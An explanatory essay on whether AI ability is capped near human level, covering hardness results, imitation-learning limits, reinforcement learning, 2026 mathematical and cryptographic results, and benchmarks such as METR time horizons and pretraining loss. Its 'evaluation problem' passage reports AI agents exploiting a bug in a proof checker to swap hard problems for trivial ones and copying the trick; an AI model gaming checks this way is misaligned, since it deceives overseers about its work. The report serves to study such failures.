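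Their criticism of benchmarks is stronger. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems in a popular coding test, which found serious flaws in 59% of them, and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. They expect machines to fail tests whose material is continually refreshed. Forecasting tournaments are already close to such a test, since the answers don't exist when the bots make their predictions. In the latest results, the bots do about as well as professional forecasters.

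### Problems that are hard to compute

Computational hardness limits performance even when nothing is random or hidden. For example, to find the shortest route that visits 20 cities and returns to the start, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to compare, and adding a 21st city multiplies that number by 20. Even if the work only doubled with each extra item, a machine a million times faster than a person could handle only 20 more items in the same time.

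*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes how the technologist Ramez Naam and others have used facts like these to argue that AI's advantage would be limited. They argue that most interesting problems get steeply harder as they grow, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. On this view, it gains only slightly more than they do, and the long-term consequences are small.

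Gwern rejects almost every step of this argument. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern finding the exact best answer in the worst case, and practical problems are often much easier. Programs have found the shortest route for a problem with 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. That route can hardly be improved, but it is far better than what a person could plan with a map.

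Some of the assumptions behind hardness results may also be wrong. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Gwern adds that a small lead can be worth a lot. A shipping company with $100 million in revenue and $97 million in costs would raise its profit by about a third if better route planning cut its costs by 1%. Leads also compound, so an investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% ends up with 45% more money after 40 years.

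These replies show that hardness doesn't imply a ceiling near human level, but not that machines will be far ahead on every hard problem. Some problems are hard to solve even approximately. In one version of 3-SAT, the aim is to meet as many conditions as possible, where each condition requires at least one of three switches to be in a stated position. Setting the switches by coin toss meets seven eighths of the conditions on average, because a condition fails only if all three of its switches are wrong. Johan Håstad proved that no efficient method can guarantee a better fraction in every case, unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

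Even that result covers only the worst case, and practical solvers handle some logic problems with millions of variables. Genewein and colleagues conclude that predicting what a superintelligence couldn't do would require proofs that a problem has no good approximate solution, and theorists have few such proofs for problems of practical interest. Often, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find it and run it.

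### Limits that apply to any system

Genewein and colleagues list six fundamental limits on a superintelligence. The table gives an example of each limit and an assessment of whether it would keep machines near human level.

| Limit | Example | Would it hold machines near human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals can't outrun light | No, it leaves room for much faster and larger systems than brains |
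| Real time | A five-year drug trial takes five years | Possibly, if nothing can replace the trial |
| Moving matter | A factory takes time, energy and materials to build | Possibly, though better designs and planning help |
| Ignorance and limited control | Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere | Only if people already make nearly the best use of the data |
| Complexity | Exact answers to large routing problems | Rarely, because approximations are often good enough |
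| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | No, since people have no known way round this either |

The time experiments take could limit how quickly a lot of scientific work gets done. If a project needs one week of thought and 50 weeks of waiting for experiments, even instantaneous thought would shorten it by only about 2%. Better thought might still help more than faster thought, by making some experiments unnecessary.

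Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated this kind of research. At each step, an agent picks the best available idea to test with probability *β*, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are useful, the agent's chance of testing a useful one is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. A strong agent (*β* = 0.9) finds useful ideas 1.7 times as fast as a weak one (*β* = 0.1) when half the ideas are useful, and 8.3 times as fast when only one in a hundred is.

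The strong agent's lead can never exceed nine, but this limit follows from the set-up, in which neither agent can think of better ideas or invent a quicker test. Waiting for tests also mattered. An agent that always chose the best idea needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

Luuk's two agents are the same in every comparison, but the stronger one's lead depends heavily on the task, so looking for one ceiling on "intelligence" is a mistake. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, election forecasting may have only a little, and weather forecasting has a lot if we compare computers with unaided people. To establish a human-scale ceiling, someone would have to show that tasks with little headroom carry most of the weight in the task distribution that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that many such tasks exist, but they name only two, and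 people already seem to have lost their lead in one.

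## Does learning from people hold a system to human level?

The way a machine learns may keep it from performing as well as a task allows. The language models behind most current AI start by imitating human writing, and a system that only copies people has no obvious way to become better than them. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by learning only from games against itself, but a system can't learn law or medicine that way.

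### What a perfect imitator would do

A language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. It gets the lowest log loss by giving every continuation, including mistakes, the same probability that it has in human writing. If 30% of the people who answer a question get it wrong, an ideal imitator also gets it wrong 30% of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that under simple assumptions such a model can't beat the best person it learned from. Suppose *k* experts answer the same questions and contribute equally to the training data. A perfect imitator then behaves as if it picked one of them at random for each answer, so its expected score is

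*R* = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *Rₖ*)/*k*.

If three experts score 60, 70 and 80, the imitator scores 70. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount of it. A model can beat its best source only if it departs from faithful copying or the experts contribute unequally.

### Cancelling out mistakes

One small departure is to change how the model chooses among its predicted continuations. Most language models have a setting for this called *temperature*, written τ. The program raises each continuation's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose half of all players find the good move in a chess position, and the rest choose between two blunders.

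| Move | Faithful copy (τ = 1) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good move | 50% | 65.8% | 99.4% |
| Blunder A | 30% | 23.7% | 0.6% |
| Blunder B | 20% | 10.5% | 0.01% |

At a low temperature, the model nearly always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted. This helps when players make different mistakes, but if 60% of them choose the same blunder, the model will choose it almost every time.

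Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained three small language models on games from the website Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training text contained only the moves and results, without the board or the rules. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. For the model capped at 1000, that is a 500-point lead over the highest-rated players in its training games, which under the Elo formula means scoring about 95% against them. The lower temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points in an average position, but by more than five in some. Much of the gain therefore came from avoiding blunders at important moments.

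The model capped at 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' choices vary less, and they found less variety in common positions as the cap rose. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but random slips don't explain the difference between 1500 and 2000. If that is right, voting can only raise a model to the level its sources would reach without random slips. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

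### Pooling what different people know

The proof also assumed that every expert contributes equally on every question, but real authors mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 20% in the other's, so each scores 55% on an equal mixture. If both wrote equally often about both fields, a faithful imitator would also score 55%. But if each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, the imitator, sampled at a temperature of 1, would be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of the time in both fields, and would beat both of its sources on the mixture.

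Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested several ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. They invented a set of facts, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand, and simulated experts who each knew some of them. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When each expert wrote mainly about their own specialty, the model could get nearly everything right even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts.

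Combining facts that no single expert had put together was harder. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another might know where the founder was born. A model trained on both correctly answered about 34% of questions like "Where was the company's founder born?" when it answered directly, compared with 20% for simple guessing shortcuts. It answered over 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step first.

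These experiments fit the everyday observation that a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and Dostoevsky. They also suggest that a system that learns from people can exceed the best individual, up to the limit of what people know collectively and whatever follows from it in a few steps. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that would make this a lasting limit. Under the *abstraction barrier*, a system trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form new ones from raw observations. They imagine training a modern model on just as much text, but with no science later than the period before Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity. The thought experiment is plausible, but nobody can run it because far too little text survives from that period.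 It also considers only a model that learns by reading. Newton could look through telescopes and test his ideas, and a machine that runs experiments could do the same, though only as fast as the experiments allow.

### Predicting text is harder than writing it

The training task doesn't limit a model to human level. A textbook might contain the line "2,021 = 43 × 47". Its author only had to multiply two numbers, but a model that predicts the line from left to right has to find the factors. Similarly, a model trained on a report of an experiment has to predict results that the report's author couldn't have predicted and simply wrote down.

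People are poor at predicting the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess each next token in random passages from the web, and showed them the correct token after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the average participant was right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and even a model with 125 million parameters, tiny for 2022, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

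Part of the gap comes from the unfamiliar way models split up text. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, people came considerably closer to the models. In another experiment, participants saw two candidates for the next token and gave the probability that each was correct. They again did worse than a small model. However, some found the scoring rule confusing, and they could choose from only eleven probabilities, so the result may partly reflect difficulty stating probabilities.

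The small models in these experiments wrote much worse than people. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh every continuation someone might write. Models can also store more facts than a person can, such as how often rare names occur. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that a good predictor may still be bad at planning. The comparison therefore shows that machines can exceed people at a task learned entirely from human data, but not that they exceed people at the work the text describes.

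A model may also have abilities its ordinary output doesn't show. A model that could predict a beginner's chess moves perfectly would play like a beginner when asked to continue a beginner's game, however much it had learned about chess. Further training can change which abilities the model uses.

### Learning from answers that can be checked

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem, a program or person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody needs to have solved the problem before if a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on a program or verifying each step of a proof.

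Training of this kind needs some successes to start from. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, 64 attempts all fail 94% of the time, and the model then learns nothing about how to succeed. If *p* is one in twenty, they all fail only 4% of the time. Training on human writing can raise *p* enough for learning to begin, even if it can't take a model past human level by itself. As the model improves, it begins to succeed occasionally on problems that were once too hard for it.

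Search can give a model better training examples than its own first guesses. In chess or Go, a program looks ahead to find a better move than its network would have chosen without search, then trains the network to choose that move directly. The next search starts from a better network. Genewein and colleagues think language models could improve similarly, by spending extra computation on an answer and then learning to produce the improved version directly. They also cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unselected output stop improving or get worse. The process therefore depends on a reliable way to tell which outputs are better.

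### An attack, an algorithm and a proof

By late 2026, general models had produced results beyond the previous human record in several technical fields. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work of an attack, so halving the strength of a 128-bit key would cut the work of breaking it from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

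The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound into its frequencies, is a rare case where we now know both the old human record and the limit. The obvious method takes about *n*² operations for *n* measurements, and the fast method engineers have used since 1965 takes about *n* log *n*. According to *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms on 6 October that need very slightly fewer operations. In November OpenAI proved that the minimum is about *n*√(log *n*) in the standard model for counting operations. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) reports that this proof has passed a computer check.

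For a million measurements, these formulas give a trillion operations for the obvious method, 20 million for the fast one and 4.5 million for the best possible. They leave out constant factors, so we can't tell from them whether the new algorithms would save time in practice. But they do show that experts had not reached the limit after about sixty years of use, even on one of the most heavily used calculations in engineering.

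The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis implies, roughly, that the number of primes up to *x* is never much more than √*x* away from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, after working on it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

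The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked the logic. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement. However, checking a proof is different from understanding it. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) notes that versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 100 pages a day, reading one would take almost seven years.

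### How much did people contribute?

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge credits both himself and Claude with a substantial part of the proof. Alpöge had a plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified problem, one of which was already new, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude made dozens of suggestions that astonished him, including the length of a chain of constructions central to the argument. A strong mathematician and a strong model therefore reached record-breaking performance together, and we don't know whether either could have done so alone.

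Claude had worked more independently on a smaller result about the same problem in August. The paper, Claude (2026), names the model as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. The programmer Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, two mathematicians rederived the argument and put it in context, and another colleague oversaw the Lean version. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces three and a half hours of work by one copy of the model. Another copy had told this one to develop a particular idea, but it found that the idea didn't work and then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested.

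People seem to have contributed less to many of OpenAI's results. Torres summarises a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. People still had to choose the problems, build the systems and write the mathematics the systems learned from.

All this refutes the claim that a system that starts by imitating people can never surpass them. A model that could only repeat or average its sources would not have broken HAWK or beaten the fast Fourier transform. The abstraction barrier is harder to rule out. According to Torres, one number theorist said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so it could be an extraordinary recombination of human concepts. Mathematicians will be better able to judge once they have extracted its main ideas.

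### Why are the same models worse than professionals?

General models still do worse than professionals at much ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

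A model that matched professionals on this test would score about 50%, or higher if there were ties, because two equally good professionals doing the same projects would each do at least as well as the other about half the time. The best model scored 41.3%, which is below professional level but closer to it than a 100% standard would suggest.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) set a stricter test, using tasks from the organisation's own research. None of six recent models produced work on any task that met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Hand-graded against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important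 findings.

A model can break records in mathematics and still fail these tests because a record requires only one success. A proof checker can pick out that success from any number of failures, while a client expects the first delivery to be right in every important respect. Suppose a project has 20 independent requirements. An agent that meets each one 83% of the time completes about 2.4% of projects. An agent that meets each one 96% of the time completes about 44%, so it still fails more than half of its projects despite doing nearly every part well. The rise in the Remote Labor Index could therefore reflect a moderate improvement in reliability on each requirement.

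The samples also differ. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's grades are averages over chosen sets of tasks, while the mathematical results are successes that companies chose to publish. We don't know how many other problems the companies tried and failed to solve. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, far more than the budget of most freelance projects. Alpöge also supplied judgement of the kind Epoch AI found lacking, such as recognising which ideas were worth pursuing.

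Finally, the statement of a famous open problem contains everything a solution has to satisfy. But an employer's standards are often unwritten, and staff learn them from colleagues over months. A model that receives only a written description may fail because it lacks information that any employee has.

### Trade-offs or missing training?

Models improved at freelance projects while they were setting mathematical records. If their uneven performance came from the trade-off Hoel described, in which getting better at proofs means getting worse at other work, we would expect them to have become worse at those projects. Their improvement doesn't completely rule out a trade-off, because newer models may use more computing power, which makes it possible to improve at both.

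Epoch AI's comparison of two models from the same period is more informative. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on its index of benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 did much better on the work of Epoch AI's staff, so that advantage didn't require a lower benchmark score. If the two models use similar resources, GPT-6.2 Astra must be below the frontier, and different training could improve its professional work without weakening the abilities that the benchmarks measure. But we don't know their resources, and Fable 5.2 may have had more.

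Missing training explains the pattern of models' strengths at least as well as a trade-off between abilities does. Models are furthest ahead of people where they can practise against an automatic checker, and they are behind where success depends on taste, context or a client's unstated wishes. A trade-off wouldn't by itself predict that pattern. KataGo's failure to handle rings of stones may have a similar cause.

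### Where nobody can easily check the answer

Human judges can help a model exceed human performance even without a formal check, because people can often recognise better work than they can produce. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts whose quality follows a bell curve. If the judges choose perfectly, the best draft will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between their ratings and true quality is *r*, the expected gain falls to

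2.5 × *r* standard deviations.

Suppose judges rate 100 drafts, and their ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with the drafts' quality. If both are normally distributed, the top-rated draft will be, on average, about one standard deviation better than the mean. Training a system on drafts chosen this way could raise the average quality of its writing, and the judges could then choose again from its new drafts. Progress would stall once the drafts were so good that the judges could no longer tell which were better, but by then the drafts could be well above the level of the judges' own writing.

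Genewein and colleagues call a broader version of this difficulty the *evaluation problem*. Once a system exceeds human level, people can't compare its answers with their own or check them quickly enough, and automatic scoring encourages cheating. In one study they describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some agents tried to report it. So even in mathematics, learning depends on a checker that is hard to cheat.

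It is not clear that progress has been slower where feedback is scarce. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, even though people have to judge the finished projects. But many freelance projects have parts that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs, and improvement on those parts may account for much of the rise. Epoch AI's tasks rely more on judgement, but it graded models at a single point in time, so its results can't show a trend.

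Using models as judges would make feedback much cheaper, but Epoch AI found that models ranked their own output above better human work. A model trained on such judgements could learn to repeat its habits instead of improving on them.

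## What evidence would tell a human-scale ceiling from a much higher one?

A machine that stops improving just short of the best professionals may have reached the limit of what any system can do, or it may only need better training data. We can't tell which from a single score, but the two explanations predict different results when developers change the system or give it more computing power.

### Four hypotheses

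For a given task, let *h* be the score of the best person and *c* the best score that any bounded system could achieve with the resources machines may plausibly have. On a scale where ratios mean something, the main possibilities are:

- With a universal human-scale ceiling, *c*/*h* is at most about 1.1 on nearly every task that matters.
- With task ceilings, *c*/*h* is close to 1 on some important tasks and much larger on others.
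- With a method ceiling, today's systems level off below *c* because of their algorithms, data or hardware.
- With a very high ceiling, *c*/*h* is at least 10, say, on tasks that carry most of the weight.

A ceiling on one method can exist alongside any of the other kinds of ceiling. For example, today's methods could stall at human level even if a different method would go a hundred times further.

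| Hypothesis | As machines near the best people | After a change of method, data or hardware | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal human-scale ceiling | Gains shrink sharply | New systems stop at about the same level | Much the same on nearly every task |
| Task ceilings | Gains shrink on some tasks only | The same tasks stay stuck | Large leads on some tasks, tiny ones on others |
| Method ceiling | Gains may shrink below, at or above human level | Progress resumes | Tasks with the same bottleneck, such as a lack of automatic checks, stall together |
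| Very high ceiling | Human level makes no difference | Further gains remain possible | Large leads on most tasks, once methods are good enough |

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop AI systems from designing ever better successors. The last column of this table adds an assessment of whether developers could get past each one.

| Kind of ceiling | What Ord has in mind | Could developers raise it? |
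|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can lose an unbalanced game | No |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The best hardware and algorithms still have only one star to draw on | Only by expanding beyond the solar system |
| Hardware paradigm | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limits | Yes, with another kind of computer |
| Algorithmic paradigm | The best neural network may be far below the best program for the same computer | Yes, with another kind of program |
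| Training data | The data lack context and things people can't put into words | Yes, if they can collect what is missing |
| Earlier limits | Progress stalls because of limitations in the AI that started the process | Yes, by starting from a better one |

None of the six refers to people. For a human-scale ceiling to be universal, the limit on intelligence, or on intelligence per unit of resource, would have to be just above human level. That would be a remarkable coincidence unless something explained it, such as evolution having nearly perfected the brain. Training data have a more obvious link to human level because people wrote most of them, but a machine can also collect data from its own experiments.

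### A worked example

Ord describes a standard equation for growth that slows as it approaches a ceiling. If *A* is a system's ability and *K* is the ceiling, then

relative growth rate = *k*(1 − *A*/*K*),

where *k* is the growth rate far below the ceiling. If the best human has an ability of 1, the ceiling reduces growth by these amounts:

| System's ability | Ceiling of 1.1 | Ceiling of 2 | Ceiling of 100 |
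|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 91% | 50% | 1% |

Suppose a system's ability doubles every year while it is far below its ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 times human level, the system takes about a year to get from half human level to human level. If the ceiling is 1.1 times human level, it takes about three years and seven months, and that slowdown would be hard to miss.

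The low ceiling is much harder to detect early on. Going from 5% to 10% of human level takes only about 25 days longer with a ceiling of 1.1 times human level than with a ceiling of 100 times, so we can learn almost nothing about where progress will end from steady progress by weak systems. We also can't tell high ceilings apart by measuring growth near human level. A ceiling of 100 reduces growth there by 1% and a ceiling of 1,000 reduces it by 0.1%, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to detect the difference.

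### Why real data are less clear

The equation assumes that *k* is constant, but companies keep spending more on AI. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective computing power grows tenfold a year by multiplying 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and rounding down. If spending stopped growing, the unrounded factor would fall from about 11 to 4.5. If ability grows as a fixed power of effective computing power, its growth rate would then drop by 38%. This drop from flat spending is close to the 45% drop that a ceiling of 1.1 times human level would cause when ability is at half human level.

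New training methods can hide the slowdown that comes from nearing a ceiling. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same change of method had reached Anthropic later. In the example, a doubling of *k* would more than cancel the 45% drop, so growth would look healthy even though the ceiling was close.

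Growth in ability can also stop accelerating before ability nears a ceiling. Ord considers AI systems that each design the next, with each generation taking less time than the last. That time can't shrink to zero, because training runs and chip factories take time. Growth would eventually settle at a fast but steady rate, perhaps long before ability levelled off.

Most scales for ability are arbitrary. Ord's example is chess, where progress has been roughly linear in Elo points. Each fixed gain in Elo multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds.

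A change of scale can even create a ceiling. Suppose the odds that a system answers a question correctly start at 1 to 1 and double every year. Its accuracy then rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%, exactly following the equation above with a ceiling of 100%. A plot of accuracy would show progress running out, even though the odds keep doubling.

Evidence that a system has passed the proposed ceiling avoids most of these problems. If a system's ability reaches 1.2 on a sound scale, the ceiling can't be 1.1, regardless of what the system cost or how it was built.

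### Scores that mislead

Most tests have a maximum score, and people usually write questions that people can answer, so the best people tend to score close to the maximum. If the best person gets 97% and a machine gets 99%, the machine leads by only two points even though it makes a third as many mistakes. A curve fitted to the machine's scores will level off just above human level, however well it would do on harder questions.

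Wrong answers in the key make this worse. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect system would score 95%, while someone who shared all the key writers' mistakes would score 100%. Automatic checks can also pass flawed work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. A model could get full marks on such a test and still do worse than a good programmer.

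The choice of tasks can also bias the comparison. Suppose machines and people are equal on average, but the machines' lead varies from task to task along a bell curve. If a company reports only the machines' best tenth of results, they will seem to be ahead by about 1.75 standard deviations on average. Researchers can create the opposite bias by building a benchmark from questions that current models get wrong.

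Some measures can rise without limit even though ability doesn't. Ord's example is the *mean time between failures*, which is how long a system works on average before making a mistake. If each task takes an hour, a system that succeeds 99% of the time fails about once every 100 hours, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails about once every 1,000. Going from 99.9% to perfect accuracy makes the time between failures infinite, though the success rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

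### What METR's time horizons measure

Ord makes the same point about METR's *time horizon*, probably the best-known measure of progress in AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

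As a simple model, suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes, it succeeds at about 87% of one-hour tasks and 99% of four-minute tasks. If training makes mistakes a hundred times rarer, the horizon rises to 483 hours, while success on one-hour tasks rises only to 99.9%. METR's horizon estimates don't rely on this model, but they can also grow enormously as accuracy approaches 100%.

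An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. Ord notes that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience. Another system might far exceed it at the same kind of work, solving harder problems with much less computing power.

Time horizons also can't measure ability beyond the human range, because a task that no person can do in any amount of time has no length on this scale. According to Ord, METR's tasks only go up to 16 hours, and METR says the current set can't measure longer horizons. If measured horizons levelled off around 16 hours, the most likely explanation would be a shortage of long tasks.

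A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suspected that a recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning catching up in scale with earlier stages of training. If so, it would have been a one-off gain that moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Anyone who had treated the faster rate as normal could then mistake the end of the boost for a ceiling.

### "No human ceiling"

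*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, starts from an assumption called "no human ceiling". This assumption combines several claims, some with stronger evidence than others.

Shah and colleagues say they "do not see any fundamental blockers" that would limit the current paradigm to human-level ability. The value of this claim depends on how thoroughly people have looked for such blockers. It also covers only fundamental ones, and a shortage of good data could hold machines back for years without being fundamental. They interpret the current paradigm broadly, so a new method that got past a blocker might count as part of the same paradigm, which makes the claim harder to refute. The mathematical results since 2025 support the claim for problems with checkable answers, but they are weaker evidence about work that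 depends on unwritten standards.

One argument for superhuman output is that machines with only human abilities could achieve things people can't by working faster and in greater numbers. For example, 1,000 copies that each work ten times as fast as a person could do ten years of one expert's work in about nine hours, if the work divides perfectly. If a tenth of the work had to be done in sequence, they would still need only about 37 days. The argument is sound for many kinds of work, but it would hold even if individual ability had a universal ceiling, so it doesn't show that any single judgement would be better than the best person's.

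They also argue that machines can work directly with kinds of data that people don't naturally understand. They cite AlphaFold, which they credit with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. AlphaFold is clearly superhuman at one task, but people were never good at seeing how a protein folds, so the human baseline was low. Its success is therefore as consistent with ceilings that differ by task as with a very high ceiling on everything.

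The plan therefore treats abilities beyond human level only as a serious possibility to prepare for. Even a 10% chance of such a system would justify preparation if the possible harm were large enough. Because people may be unable to supervise systems much more capable than themselves, the plan uses AI to help with oversight. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later and concentrates on systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

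### What a falling loss shows

A language model's *pretraining loss* is its average log loss on unseen text before reinforcement learning or other later training. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses and argued that they are key to understanding progress in AI (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

METR's analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), covers 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a year at the old rate raised the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token by about 2%, and a year at the new rate raises it by about 17%.

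A method close to its ceiling wouldn't normally behave like this. In the simplest scaling laws, the loss approaches a floor, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of what remains above the floor. If computing power grows steadily, the loss should therefore fall by less each year.

But the acceleration may be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, which fits the date of the change. Ord also suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

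Even a lasting acceleration wouldn't show how much room is left. No predictor can remove all the uncertainty from text, so loss has a floor, but we don't know how low it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki listed this unknown floor among the problems with using loss to set safety limits. If the loss is now 0.6 and falls by 0.156 a year, it would reach a floor of 0.5 in about eight months and a floor of 0.1 in a little over three years. The curve so far could look the same in both cases.

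Human level isn't a useful landmark for next-token prediction, because GPT-3 was already far better at it than people. Language models have kept improving since, so this task has no human-scale ceiling.

A flat loss is also poor evidence of a ceiling on ability, because ability can keep rising after loss stops falling. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses almost three years apart, and OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3. Their losses were about the same, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

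Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure excludes reinforcement learning by design. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress the measure misses in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among those that reason before answering, ability at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast as ability at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The leading companies' private models may behave differently.

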